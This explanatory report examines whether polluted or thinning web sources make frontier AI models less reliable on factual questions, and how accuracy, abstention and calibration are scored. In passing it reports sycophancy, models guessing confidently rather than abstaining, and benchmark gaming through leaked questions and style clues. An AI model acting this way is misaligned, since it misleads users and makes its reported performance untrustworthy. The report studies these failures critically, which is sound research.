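# Does a degraded information environment make frontier AI systems less reliable on factual questions, and how can it be measured?

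## How AI systems get their facts, and what can go wrong with the sources

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, like what a drug's side effects are, when an election is or whether a rumor is true. For most of these questions, the facts come from text written by people or, increasingly, by other models.

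An AI system's information environment is all the text it can learn from or look up. That environment degrades when false, low-quality or unsourced text makes up a larger share of what exists on the subjects people ask about, or when reliable text disappears. Degradation may or may not make the most capable systems, known as frontier systems, less reliable on factual questions. The effect depends largely on how text gets into an answer, which can happen through training, search or the user's message.

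### From the web to the weights

Training starts with a copy of the web, usually Common Crawl, a public archive that goes back to 2008. Datasets refined from it made up more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

Few developers publish a full account of how they turn crawled web pages into training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes one for its Olmo models, which are much smaller than frontier models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started with about 252.6 billion crawled documents. They removed spam, pages full of repetition and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of other documents. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. The team then used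 a small program to score each document for quality, dropped the low scorers and repeated the best documents up to seven times.

The team trained the scoring program to judge quality by comparing chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language Reddit explanations with ordinary web text. So a fluent, well-organized page can score well even if it contains a false claim. None of these filters checks statements against the facts. Removing duplicates should incidentally help a little, because it reduces a hoax pasted word for word onto a hundred sites to about one copy, but reworded versions would survive.

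In the next stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next token slightly more likely. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. This process reinforces false sentences that people often write just as it reinforces true ones. The model then goes through a shorter stage of training on selected text. For Olmo 3, nearly 6% of that text consisted of quiz questions that an OpenAI model had made from Reddit threads.

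Finally, developers train the model on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass a check. This later training can undo some of the damage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The training route is the path by which text changes a model's weights and so its later answers. With search switched off, the system answers from its weights alone, which is called a closed-book answer. These answers go out of date. For example, Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but the copy of Wikipedia in its pretraining data dates from March 2023.

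### Looking things up, and being told

When a chatbot searches, it turns the question into one or more queries. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and software fetches a few of them and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. This search route, also called retrieval, leaves the model's weights unchanged and depends entirely on the ranking. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) explain in *Data Voids* that search engines estimate which page will satisfy the searcher, using signals such as the words on the page and what earlier users did. Those signals are at best a rough guide to truth. People also rarely look past the top results. On Bing, users went to the second page for less than 3% of queries.

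The wording, language or claims in a user's prompt can also change the answer. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), Alansari and Luqman give the example of a vague request to explain recent breakthroughs in energy, to which a model might respond by inventing "quantum solar cells" and a scientist associated with them. They also describe sycophancy, a tendency to produce answers that evaluators will approve of, whether or not they are accurate. A degraded information environment can affect a chatbot through its users, for example when someone reads a hoax and asks the chatbot to elaborate on it.

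In practice, text retrieved to answer a user's question can also become training data. OpenAI, for instance, runs GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to power its search and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages for individual users. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a publisher blocks only GPTBot, its text could still enter the training data through a user's chat, provided the company trains on those conversations.

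### How an information environment degrades

Some of the pollution is deliberate. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based sites, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, most of them recycled from Russian state media and similar outlets. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that the network targets search engines and AI models more than human readers. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product to counter this problem, but there is little doubt about the aim. John Mark Dougan, whom Sadeghi calls a Kremlin propagandist, told a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish that the strategy works.

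False claims can spread without anyone intending to deceive. Many people, for example, believe and write that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis.

Bulk AI-written text is newer and harder to classify. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors over 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, and that the share has lately been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda (2026) reports only 10% of English-language pages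 in July 2026. Both teams used Common Crawl and shared a detector, so the gap probably comes from the correction and from how much AI involvement each team required before counting a page. Both figures are also lower because they include pages published before ChatGPT's launch. Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reported that Pew's share rises above a third among pages published since then.

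AI-written text degrades the information environment only where it is wrong, unsourced or crowding out something better. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, but found no statistically significant evidence that the rise had lowered factual accuracy. FlowingData found this surprising in its post *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share at 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which are small businesses and personal pages, and at 11.6% on the most-linked.

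A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Almost nobody searched for it, and most of the top results were pages that data services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone with a website and a little knowledge of how search engines work could have reached the first page of results. Voids become dangerous when many people suddenly search for the subject. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, and within hours activists had tied the killer's name to "Antifa" in search results, because there was hardly anything else to find.

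Chatbots can also repeat false claims when little else has been written about a subject. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen and reported that he had been killed in Ukraine. The only other Jepp Hansen of any note online was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to Sadeghi. All but one of the leading chatbots answered correctly about the Bucha massacre, which the world's press had covered heavily.

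The last kind of degradation is a loss. Publishers can post a file called robots.txt that asks named crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, though the big AI companies' crawlers mostly do comply. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared thousands of news sites and found that 60.0% of reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar split for GPTBot alone: 55.4% of outlets with a record of accurate reporting blocked it, and 3.7% of those with a poor one. (Both teams took their ratings from the same organization, Media Bias/Fact Check, so the two results are less independent than they look.)

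A publisher that blocks crawlers to keep its pages out of AI training may also remove them from search, because the same bot can serve several purposes. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that such bots make more than a third of classified crawler requests. A list of crawlers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that Google-Extended, the name a site uses to refuse Google's AI, covers both training Gemini and supplying it with pages to use in its answers.

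The size of the loss so far is less clear. In FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly factual news outlets supplied 0.46% of tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. Blocking may explain the drop, but so might growth in other web content. Over a similar period, the share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Copies made before a block also remain in circulation, and some newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking its rivals' crawlers.

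### Copied errors and invented ones

GPT-3's answer about knuckles is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often wrote it in the training text. Lin and colleagues, who introduced the term, contrasted this kind of error with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14812 (the right answer is 152,643). GPT-3 got the multiplication wrong because it had failed to learn how to multiply, not because it had learned that number from its training text.

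Here, a hallucination is a false statement that the model makes up, whether or not anyone wrote it before. Usage varies, and Alansari and Luqman count imitative falsehoods as one source of hallucination. The distinction is useful because only imitative falsehoods come directly from polluted sources, and hallucinations would occur even if the web contained no false statements.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of that last claim. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates in three tries, all wrong. Their explanation begins with an easier task than answering, which is sorting valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if one counts as valid whatever the model rates as likely enough. The rate at which the model produces errors then has a floor:

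$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, which pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term hardly matters. If the date never appeared in training, no pattern separates it from the wrong ones, so the sorting error is large and the floor is high. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already linked the error rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if all its training text was true.

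The 2023 proof gives no statistical reason why pretraining would cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. But if reliable publishers withdraw, some facts that used to appear many times will appear once or never, and by this argument the minimum hallucination rate rises. Losing sources can therefore lead models to invent facts, in addition to the imitative errors that added falsehoods produce.

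### What the question compares

A degraded information environment could make an AI system less reliable in several ways. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 10 by declining to answer or replying "I don't know." Degraded sources might turn 10 of its correct answers into wrong ones. They might instead turn those 10 into abstentions, which are less useful than correct answers but much safer than wrong ones. Or the counts might stay the same while the system becomes more confident in its wrong answers, which worsens its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

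Scoring rules differ in how they treat a model that declines to answer. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as truthful, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. Most popular benchmarks give such answers zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this teaches models to guess.

Whichever meaning one picks, the question calls for a comparison: the same system and the same questions, under a cleaner and a dirtier information environment. Write R(M, E) for the reliability of a system built by method M in environment E. The quantity of interest is

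$$R(M, E_{\text{clean}}) - R(M, E_{\text{dirty}})$$

with M held fixed. A chart of scores from 2022 to 2026 shows something else, because the models and the web both changed over those years. Suppose better methods added 15 points and a worse web took away 5. The chart would show a gain of 10, and the harm would be invisible. Scores can mislead in the other direction too: a company that trains its chatbot to answer where it used to decline may see more wrong answers on exactly the same web.

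To test whether false or missing text makes a model less reliable, researchers need clean and degraded versions of its sources that are otherwise the same. Training today's model on an old crawl would not provide this match, because the old crawl also lacks information about everything that has happened since. Matched versions are fairly easy to make for a handful of search results but very expensive for a frontier model's training data.

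## How factual accuracy and calibration are scored

To compare an AI system's reliability across information environments of different quality, researchers need a way to score it. Most use short-answer tests, in which each question has one brief answer, such as a name or a date. The system usually answers without consulting outside sources. Short answers are easier to grade than long replies, which can contain dozens of claims. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) leaves open whether models that improve on short answers also improve on long ones.

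### Choosing the questions

That paper introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions on subjects from art to television. One is about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that each question needed a single answer that will not change, evidence for that answer, and enough difficulty to challenge leading models. Each question also had to be answerable as of 2023. Some of the reference answers were wrong, and some topics were overrepresented. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a cleaned version with 1,000 questions.

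*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a suite of tests with a closed-book part called FACTS Parametric. Its developers started with questions that many users had shown interest in and kept the ones that were still hard for models. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the model probably saw the fact in training. The fact must also be permanent or tied to a date, so "Who was the US president in 1995?" is allowed but "Who is the US president?" is not.

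*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

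### Grading the replies

Another language model usually grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. Jackson and colleagues use four grades. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is less precise than the question required, and "28.0" is incorrect. "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted, as do hedged replies. For example, a model replied that it didn't know who devised a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Under the grader's instructions, this reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer.

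Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained replies. The test produces three main figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It is usually much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis calls it the "hallucination rate", but a wrong answer counts the same whether the model made it up or learned it from a polluted page.

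When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, 39%. Only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis reported that the best accuracy had reached 57% by the time of GPT-5.5, and that Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67%. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which is labeled version 1.1. The best accuracy has roughly doubled in a year, though the change of version makes the comparison approximate.

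Guessing rates differ far more between companies. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The current leaderboard lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, so a single model's rate may also depend on its settings.

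A low guessing rate doesn't require much knowledge. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined to answer most questions. Jackson and colleagues point out a related weakness in the index. A model that refused every question would have scored zero, which was enough for fourth place at launch.

### Two systems, three rankings

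Suppose two systems each answer the same 100 questions. The numbers are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Guessing rate | 30/40 = 75% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Score, losing 1 point per wrong answer | 30 | 45 |
| Score, losing 3 points per wrong answer | −30 | 35 |

System A is more accurate than System B but does worse on every other measure. With a penalty of *L* points per wrong answer, A scores 60 − 30*L* and B scores 50 − 5*L*, so B scores higher when *L* is above 0.4. B is the better system for almost any use in which a wrong answer does real harm.

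A's higher accuracy doesn't show that it has learned more facts than B. If B had guessed on the 45 questions it declined and got 11 right, its accuracy would have been 61%, but it would have given 39 wrong answers instead of 5.

### Does ordinary grading reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. Suppose a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. Answering then earns, on average,

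$$q - (1-q)L,$$

which beats abstaining only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). When wrong answers cost nothing, that threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

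Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing factual errors.

Two OpenAI models are real examples of systems A and B. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%, as Kalai and colleagues reported in a summary of their work. Accuracy alone would favor o4-mini, even though its guessing rate works out to 99%, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

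Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reran the comparison with and without the scoring rule in the instructions. Without it, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. With instructions to make a best guess because only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy without the rule came from caution rather than from knowing less.

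GPT-5-mini's caution was also justified. When it guessed on nearly every question, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points, from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra attempts was correct. The weights and questions were the same, so a change in instructions can affect the share of wrong answers far more than a polluted web plausibly could.

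In a further experiment in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. The remedy raised every model's score when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, although a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

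The models were overconfident in the same experiment. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero even when the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The argument's arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to show that it explains how real models behave. The experiment shows that a useful fix would lower a model's accuracy score, but it doesn't show that companies have rejected such fixes for that reason. Developers face much the same leaderboards, yet their models' guessing rates range from 4% to 59%, so training choices must matter a good deal too. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users seldom state a penalty when they ask a question, which makes tests with stated penalties less like ordinary use.

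A penalty discourages an answer only when the model is unsure of it, and this further limit matters more for polluted sources. If a model has read a false claim so often that it gives the claim a 95% chance of being true, it will repeat it even under a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues mention errors copied from training text as a separate cause but do not analyze them formally.

### Scoring confidence

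An abstention is a crude signal of doubt. A tester can get a finer one by asking the system how likely each answer is to be right, and then checking those probabilities against the results. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(f_j - o_j)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *f* is the stated probability that an answer is right, and *o* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it wasn't. Zero is a perfect score, and a system that assigns 50% to every answer gets 0.25.

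Expected calibration error (ECE) compares groups of answers instead. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, then finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc<sub>*b*</sub> is the share of them that are right and conf<sub>*b*</sub> is their average stated confidence.

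For example, a system might assign 90% confidence to five answers and 60% to another five, and get three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin, so the ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.85, which is divided by the ten answers to give a score of 0.285.

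If the system had instead assigned 60% confidence to all ten answers, its ECE would be zero because six were right, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score would improve only to 0.24, because it also depends on how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that assigned 100% to the six right answers and 0% to the four wrong ones would score zero on both measures.

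Kalai and colleagues make a related objection to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error. Evaluations therefore need to report calibration scores alongside counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Calibration can also change for reasons unrelated to the web. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A model can also match its training text well and still be wrong. If four fifths of the pages on a subject give the same false date, a model that matched those pages perfectly would give that date a probability of 80%. Good calibration in a closed-book test also doesn't guarantee good calibration once the system has read false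 search results.

### Facts that a model has but can't produce

A wrong closed-book answer may not mean that the fact was missing from the training text. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collecting more than 4 million responses from 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One study tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text of the Wikipedia article up to just before the answer. In one task the model filled in the next words, and in the other it answered a question. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the responses to either task were right. To test whether the model could recall the fact, the study asked four ordinary questions without the article. Two ran in the same direction as the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two ran in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk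 club?). The fact counted as recalled only if more than half of the responses to each of the four questions were right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. For these models, failed recall caused many more errors than missing knowledge. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly. Small models had encoded far fewer facts; the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of them.

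Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model counted as having encoded a fact if it passed either of two tasks, but counted as knowing it only if it passed all four questions. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded even on questions that followed the order of the text, compared with 74% on the reversed questions.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the former and 84.6% of the latter. If page visits roughly track how often a fact appears across the web, a loss of reliable sources could make facts harder to recall well before models stopped encoding them. However, Calderon and colleagues did not vary the number of sources, and they caution that their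 results may not apply beyond Wikipedia.

A fall in closed-book accuracy could come from worse training text or from worse recall of the same text. Asking each question with and without its original context would help separate the two causes.

### One try and sixteen

Most leaderboards give a model one try per question, which can hide unreliable answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. If a model gets *c* of *n* tries right, the chance that *k* tries drawn from them are all right is

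$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that gets five of six tries right has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is 5 in 15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiplied these four-try chances together for the four variants to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen tries right.

The best five models scored 96–98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all sixteen tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the single-try measure and by 29.4 points on the sixteen-try measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

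These percentages are not estimates of factual reliability. Kelly and colleagues mostly test perception and reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They also selected questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Only three of the 136 families test whether a model recognizes that something did not happen or does not exist.

But the method transfers well to factual questions. False text might turn an answer that was always right into one that is right seven times in ten, and a tester who asked only once would probably see no change. In a large test, this variation between runs averages out, and Jackson and colleagues found that AA-Omniscience index scores barely moved over ten repeats. However, a steady total over 6,000 questions can hide individual answers that change from run to run, and a polluted subject may account for only a handful of those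 questions.

### Why high scores say little about polluted subjects

The rules that make these tests easy to grade also exclude most of the subjects on which the information environment is worst. FACTS Parametric only includes questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, which excludes most data voids. SimpleQA requires a single, unchanging answer, which rules out breaking news, where a hoax may be the only information available. The tests also contain few questions about recent facts. SimpleQA's questions had to be answerable by 2023. When AA-Omniscience came out, all of its questions were in English, and fewer than 2% concerned facts first published in 2025.

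Selecting questions for difficulty is also a problem. Test builders discard questions that leading models already answer correctly, and the remaining questions tend to be obscure rather than disputed. Propaganda is unlikely to target a fact like the heating value of coal coke, so a model that gets it wrong has more likely made up the number than copied a popular error. *TruthfulQA* is unusual in starting from misconceptions that people hold.

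Finally, the answer key may share the model's sources. If a false claim got into Wikipedia before the model was trained and the FACTS question was written, the model would be marked right for repeating the claim and wrong for giving the true answer.

A model could score 79% on AA-Omniscience and still repeat an invented story about a dead pilot, because the test has no questions about such stories. These tests can still detect wider damage. If researchers added false text about one subject to a model's training data and the model's SimpleQA score then fell, the damage would have spread to facts the false text never mentioned.

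## Whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and why

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how often models give imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, proverbs and conspiracy theories. The team wrote questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. They tested these on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more of the same kind without testing them on the model.

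GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoiding false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

Larger models were mostly less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters (weights) answered "You smash a mirror." The version with 175 billion parameters answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the open GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

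This pattern, called inverse scaling, would be expected if the errors come from the training text, because a larger model reproduces that text more closely, including its superstitions. Odd wording might also have caused the larger models' errors, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in TruthfulQA questions to make ordinary trivia questions with the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on those. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores, so the wording probably didn't cause most of the errors.

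### Larger models no longer do worse

The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reported that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Scores also seem to rise with size among base models, which have only been pretrained. Chat models still score well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from later training.

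Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may come from the test being well known. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so they could easily be in the training data. Lin, Chua and Evans add that developers may use later training to make models do well on TruthfulQA or similar questions.

It is hard to tell how much this inflates the scores. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for similar leakage in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They rewrote 100 questions so that each referred to its subject indirectly. The accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points overall, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Memorization of the original questions could explain the drop, but indirect questions are also harder to understand.

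### Passing the test without reading the questions

Many testers use a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA because it is easy to grade. The original version listed several wrong answers, often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer. Nearly all the models they tried did better on the new version, so those models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much.

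The new version also contains clues to the right answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of an answer's style: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, and the number, length and variety of its words. The classifier had no access to the questions or to information about whether anything was true, but it still told right answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

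The classifier relies mostly on negation to tell true answers from false ones. Namjoo and colleagues report on the project page for *Judging by the Cover* that 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the negation count, the classifier's accuracy falls to 62.5%.

According to the project page, the classifier also beat 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026. That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the leaderboard scores measure how models answer the questions. The leaderboard is also a poor guide to frontier systems, since its top entry in May was Granite 3.3 8B, a small model.

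Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most revealed the correct answer. They kept 476 of 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on these fell to 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one. However, the cleaning removed a far larger share of some subjects than others. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category, but only 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. It also does not address leakage into training data, since every remaining pair was already public.

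The style clues are a serious problem for anyone who trains a truth detector on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine such detectors and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. A detector built on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time. Training on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. It is less clear whether chatbots use the same clues. A model that has to write its own answer has no options to compare, although it could still learn that "no" is usually a safe reply to a question about a myth. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right reply.

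### Myths that newer models accept

Results on other sets of misconceptions are mixed. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 myths, such as "We only use 10% of our brains," and asked whether each was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The comparison figures for people, from an earlier study of psychology students, were 51% and 63%.

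Those results probably overstate the models' accuracy. All 50 statements count as false, so a model that answered "False" every time would get a perfect score. The list comes from a 2009 book written to debunk these myths, and psychologists have reused it in several studies since, so the training data may well contain refutations of these exact statements. A few items are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people.

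*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) had the opposite result with 28 statements about autism. Some were myths and some were facts, so a model could not score well by always answering "False". The models were wrong 44.8% of the time on average, and the human participants 36.2%. The figure for models combines several systems, and one of them may have done well. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which could have helped them recognize some of the myths.

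A model that rejects a myth when asked about it directly may still go along with it in conversation. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of 100 patients' questions, but in 73% it also gave advice that accommodated a false assumption. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that GPT-5's belief in false claims started low and rose after it was given deceptive evidence.

Koopman and Zuccon also had the models write passages arguing for and against each myth, then gave the passages back to them. After reading the arguments against, three of the four models rejected every myth. After reading the arguments in favor, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini accepted 51%. The models evidently learned enough in training to argue either side, so it matters why their answers usually favor one side when they are given no passage.

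### Frequency

When the training text contradicts itself, the simplest expectation is that the model will give each version a probability that matches its share of the pages. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer would then repeat the most common version every time, even if only a slim majority of the pages supported it.

How often a fact appears in the training data affects whether a model learns it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

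The document counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves, but people who had the background text did best on the questions with the lowest document counts.

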